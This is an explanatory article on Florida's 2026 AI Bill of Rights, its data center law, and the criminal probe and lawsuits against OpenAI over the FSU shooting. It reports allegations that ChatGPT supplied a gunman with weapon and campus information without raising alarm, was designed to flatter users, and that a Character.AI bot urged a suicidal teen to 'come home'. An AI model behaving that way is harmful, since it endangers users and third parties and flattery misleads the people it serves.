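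Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed the AI Bill of Rights as SB 482 on 22 December. Representative Alex Rizo filed an identical bill, HB 1395, in the House. The provisions below come from the version the Senate approved in March, *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Florida Senate, 2026).

### What the bill would have required

The bill's title refers to a list of twelve rights near the start of the text, such as the right to know whether one is communicating with a person or a machine. The list would have changed little, because residents could exercise these rights only "in accordance with existing law" and the bill expressly created no new entitlements. MultiState's *Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" Tackles Chatbots and Privacy* pointed this out early in the session. The enforceable duties were in the later sections.

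The strictest of these duties fell on companies offering companion chatbots. The bill defined a companion chatbot as a system capable of meeting a user's social needs by remembering earlier sessions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a personalized dialogue. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT would have qualified, since it can do all three but many people use it only for work. The definition excluded chatbots used only for customer service, internal business tasks or research. It also excluded those in video games and theme parks, provided they discussed only the game or park and avoided subjects such as mental health.

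SB 482 would have barred anyone under 18 from holding an account on a companion chatbot platform without the consent of a parent or guardian. It set no minimum age, unlike HB 3, which bars children under 14 from certain social media platforms even with parental consent. The drafters otherwise took much from HB 3, including its deadlines for closing accounts and its penalties.

Platforms would also have had to take "reasonable measures" to keep their chatbots from producing "materials harmful to minors" or encouraging the conduct shown in them. Florida's age verification law for pornography, the source of the phrase "harmful to minors", uses it to mean sexual material. The bill therefore did not expressly require platforms to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, although it did require them to offer parents an alert if a child spoke of self-harm. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill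 Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), California's chatbot law goes further on this point because it requires operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content.

A separate disclosure rule would have required anyone who made a bot available to people in Florida to tell users of all ages, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour, that they were not talking to a human. The only exemption was for bots that a business's employees use internally, so a dental practice with an automated booking assistant on its website would have had the same duty as OpenAI.

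SB 482's rule on personal data was very broad. It would have barred any "artificial intelligence technology company", a term that included any organization that "implements artificial intelligence technology", from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless nobody could reasonably link it to a person or device. Florida's 2023 privacy law contains similar safeguards for data of this kind, but mostly for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while SB 482 had no revenue threshold. The bill made an exception for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes, but none for disclosures the user had agreed to. Read literally, it would have stopped a shop that used AI from giving a customer's address to a delivery firm. It did not restrict what data companies could collect or use to train their models.

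The bill would have changed less on name and likeness. Florida already forbids the commercial use of a person's name or likeness without consent, and SB 482 would have said explicitly that this includes likenesses made with generative AI. As under the existing statute, the person depicted could have sought an injunction, damages (including the royalty a license would have cost) and punitive damages. *Mind the Gap* describes the provision as an attempt to close a gap in the law. For advertising, the gap was probably small, because the existing phrase "other likeness" seems broad enough to cover a synthetic image. The provision would not have covered a noncommercial deepfake made to humiliate someone.

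A 2023 law bars state and local bodies from signing contracts that would give personal information to companies tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or the Maduro government in Venezuela. SB 482's section on government contracts would have extended the ban from 1 July 2026 to all AI contracts with such companies, even those that involved no personal data. Bidders would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that none of these governments owned or controlled them and that they were not based or incorporated in those countries. The ban would have applied to suppliers, not models, so an American company could apparently still have sold the state a service built on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

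The bill would have barred schools from giving children AI teaching tools before grade 6 except under staff supervision, for translation help or to accommodate a disability. For older students under 18, schools would have had to notify parents and let them opt out, and public schools would have had to offer another activity without penalty.

Only the attorney general's department could have enforced the chatbot, disclosure and data rules. It would have done so under FDUTPA, with a penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, five times the act's usual maximum. For the rules on minors and companion chatbots, the department would have had to prove that a violation was knowing or reckless, and a court could have added punitive damages for a consistent pattern of such violations. The disclosure and data rules did not require such proof, so an honest mistake could have led to a large penalty.

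The bill softened enforcement with a "cure period", which let the department give a company 45 days to fix a violation. If the company fixed it to the department's satisfaction, the department could not sue. The department did not have to offer this period, and could not offer it to a platform that had knowingly disregarded a child's age. According to the Florida Senate's February staff analysis, the department asked for $987,062 to hire four more attorneys and two financial investigators.

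### A 15-year-old opens an account

Suppose that a 15-year-old living in Florida had signed up with a company whose product clearly met the definition of a companion chatbot. If the bill had become law, the company would have had to do the following:

1. Identify the user as a minor in Florida. The bill set no method for checking age. Asking for a date of birth might have been enough, because only knowing or reckless violations carried a penalty, but a company that ignored obvious signs of youth would have been taking a risk.
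2. Refuse the account until a parent or guardian consented. The bill did not explain how to confirm that the consenting adult was really the child's parent.
3. Give that parent copies of all conversations on request, and the power to limit the hours and days of use and to block contact with other account holders. The parent could also choose to receive a prompt warning if the teenager expressed a wish to hurt themselves or anyone else.
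4. Tell the teenager that the chatbot was AI. At the start of each conversation and at least once an hour after that, remind them that it was not human and that they should take a break.
5. Take reasonable measures against sexual material.
6. Close the account within 5 business days if the teenager asked, or within 10 if the parent did, and permanently delete the personal information unless another law required the company to keep it.

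If the company had knowingly or recklessly failed to meet any of these requirements, the attorney general could have sued for up to $50,000 per violation. Someone suing on the teenager's behalf could have recovered up to $10,000 plus legal costs, if the suit began within a year of when the teenager knew or should have known of the violation.

If a 15-year-old had claimed to be 19 but the company's advertising system classed the account as a minor's, the company would have had to close it unless a parent consented. But it would first have had to give the account holder 90 days to dispute the decision, so the teenager could apparently have kept talking to the chatbot during that time.

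The parental controls would also have reduced teenagers' privacy. Parents could have read every conversation, and the bill made no exception for a child who had told the chatbot about abuse at home.

### Passage through the Senate

The Senate Commerce and Tourism Committee approved SB 482 by 10 to 0 on 21 January 2026, and the Appropriations Committee approved it by 18 to 0 on 18 February, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026).

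Appropriations also rewrote much of the text. The original definition of a companion chatbot covered systems with "anthropomorphic features" that could sustain a relationship over several interactions, which describes most modern chatbots. The committee replaced it with the narrower test based on memory, emotional questions and personalized dialogue. It also added the cure period, the theme park exemption and an exception for news reports that use AI-generated likenesses. These changes generally made the bill easier on business. The committee also added the school rules and three more rights concerning chatbots that imitate living people or copyrighted characters.

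The Senate adopted two more amendments on the floor on 4 March. The restriction on AI tools before grade 6 seems to have come from these, since it is not in the February staff analysis. Leek opened the debate with the case of a 14-year-old Orlando boy. When the boy began considering suicide, a chatbot told him to "come home", according to *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* (Russon, 2026). Leek also spoke of an "inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain relationships that users believe are real, as reported in WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026).

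The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2. Both opponents, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, were Republicans, according to Costeines (2026) in *Florida Senate Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Unlikely*. Grall sits on the 18-member Appropriations Committee, which had approved the bill with 18 votes two weeks earlier, so she must have supported it then.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

On the day of the floor vote, the business lobby group Associated Industries of Florida (AIF) opposed the bill in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). AIF objected to the bill's broad scope, the privacy risks of checking users' ages, duplicative compliance requirements and greater exposure to lawsuits. It also thanked Leek for starting the discussion and welcomed the progress in the latest amendment.

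The privacy objection was the hardest to answer. A company must know which users are under 18 to reliably get consent for them, and finding out may mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. *AI Governance*, a review of the session by FSU College of Law, found that how to verify age without creating new privacy risks was still unresolved when the session ended. Senate staff answered that many "minimally invasive" methods now exist. Florida's pornography law already defines one, in which an independent third party checks the user's age and may not keep the personal information afterward, but SB 482 did not adopt it.

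The staff analysis also described the free speech problem but did not say how a court would resolve it. It quoted federal trial judges in Ohio and Arkansas who had ruled against parental consent and age verification requirements for social media, but also cited the US Supreme Court's June 2025 decision upholding Texas's age checks for pornography sites. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling in favor of HB 3 came in October 2026, seven months after SB 482 died. It would have helped Florida more than any of these decisions because it concerned a similar consent rule and binds the federal trial courts in the state.

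Unlike HB 3, SB 482 defined the services it covered partly by their output. Its definition of a companion chatbot included asking "emotion-based questions", so a company could have argued that the bill regulated the content of speech.

*Mind the Gap* also raised the problem of compelled speech, a legal duty to say something. The notice that a chatbot is not human would probably have been fairly safe from this objection because it states a plain fact about the service, much like the disclosures in SB 7072 that the Eleventh Circuit found likely valid. But a court might have questioned whether adults need to be told every hour.

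The bill was vague in places. It didn't define "personal information" or specify how often a chatbot must ask about feelings to count as a companion. It let companies defend themselves with evidence that they followed the "AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001", but these are two separate documents from different standards bodies. The Senate responded to complaints about scope mainly by narrowing the definition in February. The bill also let the attorney general's department write detailed rules, which could have settled some of these questions, but companies would have had to wait for them.

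Small firms had reason to worry about cost because neither the disclosure rule nor the data rule exempted them. The cure period would have protected many of them after a first mistake, but only if the department chose to offer it. AIF's complaint about lawsuits was weaker because the new companion chatbot rules would have let only minors sue, for a modest sum, and the disclosure and data sections expressly barred private suits under FDUTPA.

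The bill's consent rule would have overlapped with COPPA for children under 13, but it would also have covered those aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA does not. Leek's general answer to critics was that he wanted transparency and accountability without hindering technology.

### Why the House did not act

HB 1395 went to a House subcommittee in January and never left it. Another House bill on the subject, HB 659 by Representative Hunschofsky, died in a different subcommittee. SB 482 reached the House on 5 March and was still pending there when the regular session ended on 13 March. A linked Senate bill, which would have kept information about the attorney general's chatbot investigations confidential, also died.

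House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, gave two reasons, one of them procedural. He told reporters in March that the House would not take up a bill that "hasn't moved in the House", according to News From The States. This explains little, because the speaker appoints the committee chairs who decide which bills move.

Perez's main reason was that he considered AI a federal matter. He called it a national security concern "bigger than just one state" and expected Congress to act "soon", according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). He said that DeSantis was right to want to protect children, but that Trump's executive order had made clear who should set AI policy. Representative Sam Garrison, then in line to succeed Perez as speaker, agreed.

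The executive order only partly supports this argument, because its child safety exception would cover most of SB 482's chatbot rules. Perez's argument was stronger for the rules covering adults, since federal officials might have objected to requiring an hourly notice from every bot. His prediction about Congress proved wrong, at least in 2026. Representative Anna Eskamani, an Orlando Democrat, had said in April that Congress would not act, partly because of the tech companies' influence. The House kept to Perez's position until November 2026.

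Perez was also under pressure from Washington. WLRN reported that the Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill. In March, one of the country's leading pro-AI political committees gave $5 million to US Representative Byron Donalds, the favorite to succeed DeSantis as governor. The donation showed Florida Republicans that the industry was ready to spend heavily in the state. Donalds had no vote in the Florida House, however, and the donation is not evidence that money influenced Perez.

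Perez's long-running feud with DeSantis may also help explain the bill's failure, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same month the House voted 92 to 16 to pass the data center bill, which DeSantis also wanted. Perez's deference to the White House on AI fits both decisions better, since the data center bill dealt with electricity rates, water and zoning, which states have long regulated.

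### The April special session

In a proclamation of 15 April, DeSantis (2026) added the AI Bill of Rights and a bill on vaccine exemptions to the agenda of a special session on redrawing Florida's congressional districts. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the AI bill as SB 2-D on 24 April. Senate President Ben Albritton had said it would be identical to the March version.

When the session opened on 28 April, Perez announced that the House would deal only with the district map. He noted that no House member had filed a bill on AI or vaccines, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026). DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with a "Big Tech cartel". The lack of a House sponsor suggests that DeSantis had little support in the chamber, although members may also have seen no point in filing a bill the speaker had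 already rejected.

The Senate passed SB 2-D the same day anyway, by 37 to 1, but the bill died in the House. The roll call (Florida Senate, 2026) lists Leek and one other senator as excused and Grall as the only opponent. Since the Senate has 40 seats, Gaetz must have changed his mind and voted for the bill.

Grall's objection was the opposite of AIF's. She said that the bill weakened protections for parents and that legislators had "lulled parents into believing" they were protecting children when they were not. The bill's text partly supported her criticism, because it included neither a way to check ages nor an express duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. She also called it "despicable" that an advertisement for the bill, which DeSantis had shared, portrayed its opponents as sympathizers of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

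### The data center law

The other half of DeSantis's plan passed as SB 484, sponsored by Senator Bryan Avila, a Miami Springs Republican. DeSantis signed it on 7 May 2026. The provisions on local planning took effect immediately and most of the others on 1 July. The text, the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), regulates the buildings and their use of power and water, regardless of what the computers inside are used for, and does not mention AI.

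The electricity rules apply to any customer that expects to draw 50 megawatts or more at its monthly peak in a single location. When a utility builds power lines or a generating plant for such a customer, it can spread the cost over everyone's bills, and households may keep paying if the customer uses less power than planned or leaves. The law requires utilities to write tariffs (their published rates and conditions) that "reasonably ensure" each large customer pays the full cost of serving it. It also prohibits shifting the risk of nonpayment to other ratepayers.

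The Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, may let a utility do this by demanding a financial guarantee, charging a minimum amount for reserved capacity even if the customer does not use it, or imposing a fee for leaving a contract early. Utilities had until 1 October 2026 to file their tariffs for approval. How much protection households get depends on what the commission accepts as reasonable. The requirement does not apply to city-owned utilities or electric cooperatives, because Florida's definition of a public utility excludes them.

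Other provisions prevent a customer from splitting its load into smaller connections to stay below 50 megawatts. Utilities may not knowingly supply a large customer that is based in a country of concern or controlled by its government. Their contracts must also let them cut power to a data center during an emergency to keep the grid stable.

A large data center now needs a public hearing before it can get a water permit. The authorities must deny the permit if the water use would harm local water resources or if local zoning forbids it. They must require reclaimed water where it is available at the property and practical to use. An application for 100,000 gallons a day or more must also list every source and loss of water and include a conservation plan.

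That threshold exempts some very large projects from the extra paperwork. In April 2026, Fort Meade's city commission approved an agreement for a 4.4-million-square-foot data center that would use up to 50,000 gallons of water a day, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). State commerce secretary Alex Kelly called the project "fundamentally flawed". If that estimate of water use is right, the developer would not have to submit the detailed water plan, though it would still need a hearing if it applied for a water permit.

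The law confirms that local governments keep their existing planning powers over data centers. DeSantis described this loosely as letting them reject data centers. The law also stops developers from claiming the special treatment Florida gives electric substations, which could otherwise have weakened local control.

The law also cuts the maximum time that data center plans can stay confidential from 24 months to 12. Economic development agencies can no longer extend the initial 12-month period for these projects, but residents may still not learn of a proposal for a year.

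Avila argued that Florida should avoid what happened in Virginia, where he said ratepayers had seen "dramatic increases" after data centers arrived. Business groups replied that the bill singled out data centers for permits that other large industrial users do not need. This criticism applies to the water rules but not to the electricity rules, which would also cover a steel mill that drew 50 megawatts.

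The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 26 February. The House then replaced the entire text, and on 13 March the Senate accepted the new version 31 to 6, according to the Florida Senate's *Data Centers* (2026). DeSantis had wanted a broader law and called the result both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". Legislators may return to the subject after 1 July 2027, the deadline for an independent study of the effects of large data centers on Florida's economy, energy costs, water, land and public health.

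## The criminal investigation of OpenAI after the Florida State University shooting

On 21 April 2026, a week before the Florida House refused for the second time to take up the AI Bill of Rights, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. He was investigating the company because the accused gunman had discussed guns, school shootings and the campus with ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, Uthmeier does not appear to have charged OpenAI or anyone who works there. A murder charge would probably fail unless prosecutors could show that someone at the company intended the crime. Victims have also sued OpenAI for damages, and most of their claims do not require proof of intent.

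### The shooting and the chat logs

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire outside FSU's student union and then went inside. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a visiting executive of the food service company Aramark. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that six other people were wounded, though a lawsuit by Chabba's widow gives the number as five. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old FSU student.

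Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reported that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. His trial has been delayed from October 2026 until at least June 2027, according to Chaney's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

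Florida investigators obtained records of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, describes many of them in her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), which refers to hundreds of chats over several months. Ikner wrote about loneliness, depression, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of guns, and ChatGPT identified the guns and gave him information about them. He asked what makes a school shooting national news and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU, and then what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT answered these questions. It had also advised him to see a therapist when he described his depression, and twice referred him to a suicide hotline.

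The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Uthmeier, describing the logs at his press conference, said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on his choice of weapon and ammunition. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objected to the word "advised", arguing that ChatGPT had given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously show an intent to kill.

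The replies Joshi quotes about news coverage and the campus support Reason's description, since they give information without urging Ikner to do anything. But Reason's argument is strongest when each question is considered separately. Someone who had read the whole history, including the last questions about FSU, would have had good reason to be alarmed. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read it before the attack.

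### How the investigation became criminal

Uthmeier began with a broader inquiry. WFSU (2026) reported on 9 April that he would subpoena OpenAI about its possible role in the shooting and had also raised concerns about self-harm and the company's international data practices. He announced the inquiry after Ikner's ChatGPT records were released, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

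The inquiry became criminal on Tuesday 21 April, after state prosecutors had made an initial review of the logs. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what the Office of Statewide Prosecution demanded from the company:

- All policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, with the dates of any changes.
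- The same for cooperation with the police, including policies on reporting possible past, present or future crimes.
- Charts showing OpenAI's senior managers, and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT, on three dates: 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and the day of the shooting.
- Everything the company had said publicly about the shooting.

These requests would help prosecutors work out who was responsible for ChatGPT's handling of dangerous users and what rules those people followed. Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The published list does not include employees' emails or safety test results, which would be better evidence of what particular people knew, but prosecutors could still ask for them.

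The same announcement cited Florida's earlier work on AI-related crime, such as a 135-year prison sentence for a man whose collection of child sexual abuse material was partly AI-generated. It also mentioned HB 1159, a March 2026 law that made offenses involving such AI-generated material second-degree felonies. Those measures punish people who misuse AI, whereas Uthmeier was now considering whether to prosecute OpenAI, the company that made the tool.

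His prosecutors may also lack jurisdiction. The shooting took place in a single judicial circuit, and the Office of Statewide Prosecution can charge only crimes that span more than one. The office could argue that OpenAI's conduct reached users across the state, but a judge might ask how that conduct formed part of a murder in Tallahassee. The local state attorney, whose office is prosecuting Ikner, could avoid this problem by bringing the charge instead.

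### Aiding a crime under Florida law

Under Florida's law on principals, a person who helps someone commit a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out, and need not be present when it happens. To convict a helper of murder, prosecutors must prove three things:

1. Someone committed or attempted the murder. Prosecutors do not have to convict the gunman first, but they must prove his crime again at the helper's trial.
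2. The helper said or did something that assisted, encouraged or advised him.
3. The helper consciously intended the murder to happen and meant the words or acts to contribute to it.

In his announcement, the attorney general explained the first two requirements but not the third. He also said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", which became his best-known remark about the case. Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026) reported that he tied this claim to the state's law on aiding and abetting.

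Suppose a gun shop clerk had given Ikner the same answers. The first requirement would be met if Ikner committed the murders, and the second might be, since explaining how a weapon works can help someone use it. But a clerk who answers a customer's questions without knowing about a planned murder does not intend one, and carelessness would not be enough. If the clerk had listened to Ikner for months, heard his questions about a shooting at FSU and kept helping, a jury could infer that the clerk wanted the attack to succeed, or that the clerk was only foolish or indifferent. Uthmeier's remark is therefore too strong even if applied to a person, because the answers alone would not justify a murder charge.

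The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under a federal antiterrorism law. It held unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely because the group used their platforms and their algorithms recommended its posts. The Court required a helper to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably. The decision does not bind Florida courts applying Florida criminal law, but the justices drew on the same common-law tradition. Florida could point to an important difference, since ChatGPT replied individually to the gunman's own questions, while the platforms treated the Islamic State's posts like any others.

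Prosecutors would have to prove their case against OpenAI or its employees, because ChatGPT cannot be a defendant. Florida's statutes define a "person" to include corporations but do not mention software. A court would therefore not need to decide whether a chatbot can form intent.

### How a company could be guilty of homicide

Uthmeier said he was considering criminal liability for the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). American courts usually hold a company criminally liable by attributing an employee's crime to it. The employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A murder charge would therefore require an OpenAI employee who knew about the plan and meant to help, and no public evidence points to one.

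Prosecutors sometimes try to get around this by combining what several employees knew. A federal appeals court accepted that method in a 1987 case about the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash transactions. The method would be of limited use here because employees' combined knowledge does not show that any of them wanted a murder.

Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more realistic charge than murder. It requires no intent to kill, but the negligence must amount to a reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors could argue that managers knew ChatGPT might help violent users and released it without adequate safeguards. Uthmeier's question about who "should have done what" fits this theory much better. The main difficulty would be proving causation, since OpenAI would answer that the gunman made his own decision to kill and could have found the same facts elsewhere.

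Florida has charged a company with homicide before. In 1999 prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance firm, with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter over the 1996 crash of a ValuJet airliner in the Everglades. SabreTech's workers had improperly prepared oxygen generators that caught fire in the cargo hold. The state dropped the homicide charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to a hazardous waste offense and agreed to donate $500,000. The chain of causes was simpler than it would be in a case against OpenAI, because no one had deliberately brought down the plane.

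Legal scholars were discussing this gap before the shooting. Mihailis Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies will escape liability as they move decisions from employees to algorithms. He proposed that courts sometimes treat a company as intending what its automated systems decide. That rule would be very useful to Uthmeier, but it would require a change in the law. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered punishing AI systems directly in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They found a coherent case for it but rejected it, preferring wider civil liability and modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people.

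Michigan Public reported that Uthmeier was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable and accepted that the investigation was entering uncharted territory. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that in September he proposed a statute that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. He would have less need for such a law if existing law clearly covered the FSU case. A new criminal statute could not apply to the shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

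### OpenAI's answer and the state of the investigation

OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy but told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She said the company had contacted law enforcement after the shooting to share information about the suspect's account and was still cooperating. OpenAI also told The New York Times that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged illegal activity, according to Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Allegedly Aiding FSU Shooter*.

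The information was publicly available, which is a good argument against the claim that ChatGPT made the attack possible. It is a weaker response to the complaint that OpenAI missed the warning signs, because OpenAI's systems, unlike a library book, recorded months of Ikner's conversations.

Uthmeier filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). News coverage still mentioned the criminal investigation as late as 29 September (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). As of early December, Uthmeier does not appear to have announced the end of that investigation.

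Ikner's trial gives prosecutors a reason to be careful about the timing of any charges against OpenAI. If the state formally accused the company of helping to plan the murders, his lawyers could cite the accusation when asking a jury to spare his life. Prosecutors would then have to argue at his trial that he was fully responsible while arguing in the OpenAI case that ChatGPT had significantly influenced him.

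### The victims' lawsuits

At least four people have sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee over the shooting. Joshi filed first, on 10 May 2026, and also named Ikner as a defendant. Two survivors, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, filed parallel suits on 14 July (*Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026; *Madison Askins complaint*, 2026). Mall also sued Altman personally. A third survivor, Reese Gourley, is seeking punitive damages from OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

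The initials in the case numbers suggest that the court first assigned Joshi's suit to Judge Mark Walker, Mall's to Judge Allen Winsor and Askins's to Judge Robert Hinkle. Walker and Hinkle blocked Florida's two social media laws. If the suits stay with different judges, they could rule differently on the same evidence.

The plaintiffs rely on ordinary injury law, since FDUTPA excludes claims for death or injury. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Joshi makes several claims against the company:

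- *Negligence and gross negligence.* OpenAI failed to take reasonable care to prevent a danger it could foresee.
- *Defective design.* ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous as a product. Under strict liability, Joshi would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, only that the design was defective and caused the death. She makes a separate claim for negligent design.
- *Failure to warn.* OpenAI knew of risks that it did not disclose.

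Courts use two tests for a design defect, and Joshi says ChatGPT fails both. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. She says OpenAI could have used safer designs, including software that detects dangerous intent across many conversations and a system that sends alarming ones to human reviewers.

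Mall develops the design claim in *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*. She argues that OpenAI's engineers control ChatGPT's personality, its memory of earlier conversations and its "sycophancy", the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. She says these design choices made ChatGPT a supportive companion to a disturbed young man, and that in May 2024 OpenAI had begun to relax its rules on refusing dangerous topics. She also quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

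Some of this evidence is weaker because it dates from after the shooting. OpenAI released the best-known example of sycophancy, a ChatGPT update it later withdrew for being too flattering, on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so the update cannot have affected Ikner. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations in August 2025. In the same post, it said that human reviewers examine conversations in which users plan to harm others and may refer cases to the police, but the post does not show that this system was working in April. Still, the plaintiffs could use the post to argue that human review was feasible, and they could demand internal records showing when OpenAI learned of each problem.

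Mall also alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be very hard to prove because the information was available elsewhere. Joshi's claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and failed to raise an alarm is easier to believe, but she would still have to show that a warning would probably have led someone to stop him.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits before trial. In response to one plaintiff, apparently Joshi, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later filing against three of the suits, OpenAI said that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable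 For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The argument about knowledge may not succeed this early, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must generally assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Joshi alleges that the conversations made the danger clear. The judge could decide now whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, since that is a legal question. Courts are usually reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but they make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct created a foreseeable risk.

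The product argument also has support in older cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers became critically ill from mushrooms they had used it to pick. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT's answers are information, like the text of that guide. The plaintiffs can reply that they are suing over the systems that produce and monitor those answers. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's requests as of early December 2026.

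### *Garcia* and the free speech defense

OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. Joshi told the court that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Another federal court in Florida had already considered the defense in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which arose from the death of the Orlando boy whose story Senator Leek told in opening debate on the AI Bill of Rights.

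Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024. He had become obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google that October. Futurism reported that the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case mainly on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the law protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide.

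Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not matter whether a chatbot has rights. But she doubted that the chatbot's output was speech, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. The defendants had compared the output to the dialogue of video game characters, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

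Conway's ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. She said only that she was not prepared to treat chatbot output as speech at that stage, leaving open whether it could ever be speech. The Associated Press reported that she had rejected the defense "at least for now" (carried by WUFT, 2025). The company could have raised it again with evidence about how people design the characters and what users get from them. Conway also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction would help the FSU plaintiffs answer OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is not a product.

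The free speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled before an appeals court decided the question. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. Conway's order therefore binds no other judge, though the judges in Tallahassee, who sit in a different federal district, may find it persuasive.

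Hinkle's June 2026 ruling that the First Amendment covers algorithms built on human standards might help OpenAI in that court. OpenAI could argue that the rules it writes for ChatGPT's behavior are such standards. Mall's argument that engineers control the chatbot's personality might even support this defense, because it suggests that ChatGPT's answers reflect human choices.

Even if a court treated the answers as speech, OpenAI could still be liable. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and courts have usually rejected claims that a publisher was merely careless about what readers might do. The FSU plaintiffs would probably have a stronger claim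 over ChatGPT's failure to flag Ikner for human review, because that claim does not depend on holding OpenAI liable for any particular answer.

### Section 230

*Garcia* offers little guidance on Section 230, the other main defense for online companies, because Character Technologies did not raise it in its motion to dismiss. Under that law, no provider of an interactive computer service may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a gunman had found the same answers in a post on a social network, Section 230 would probably have protected the network.

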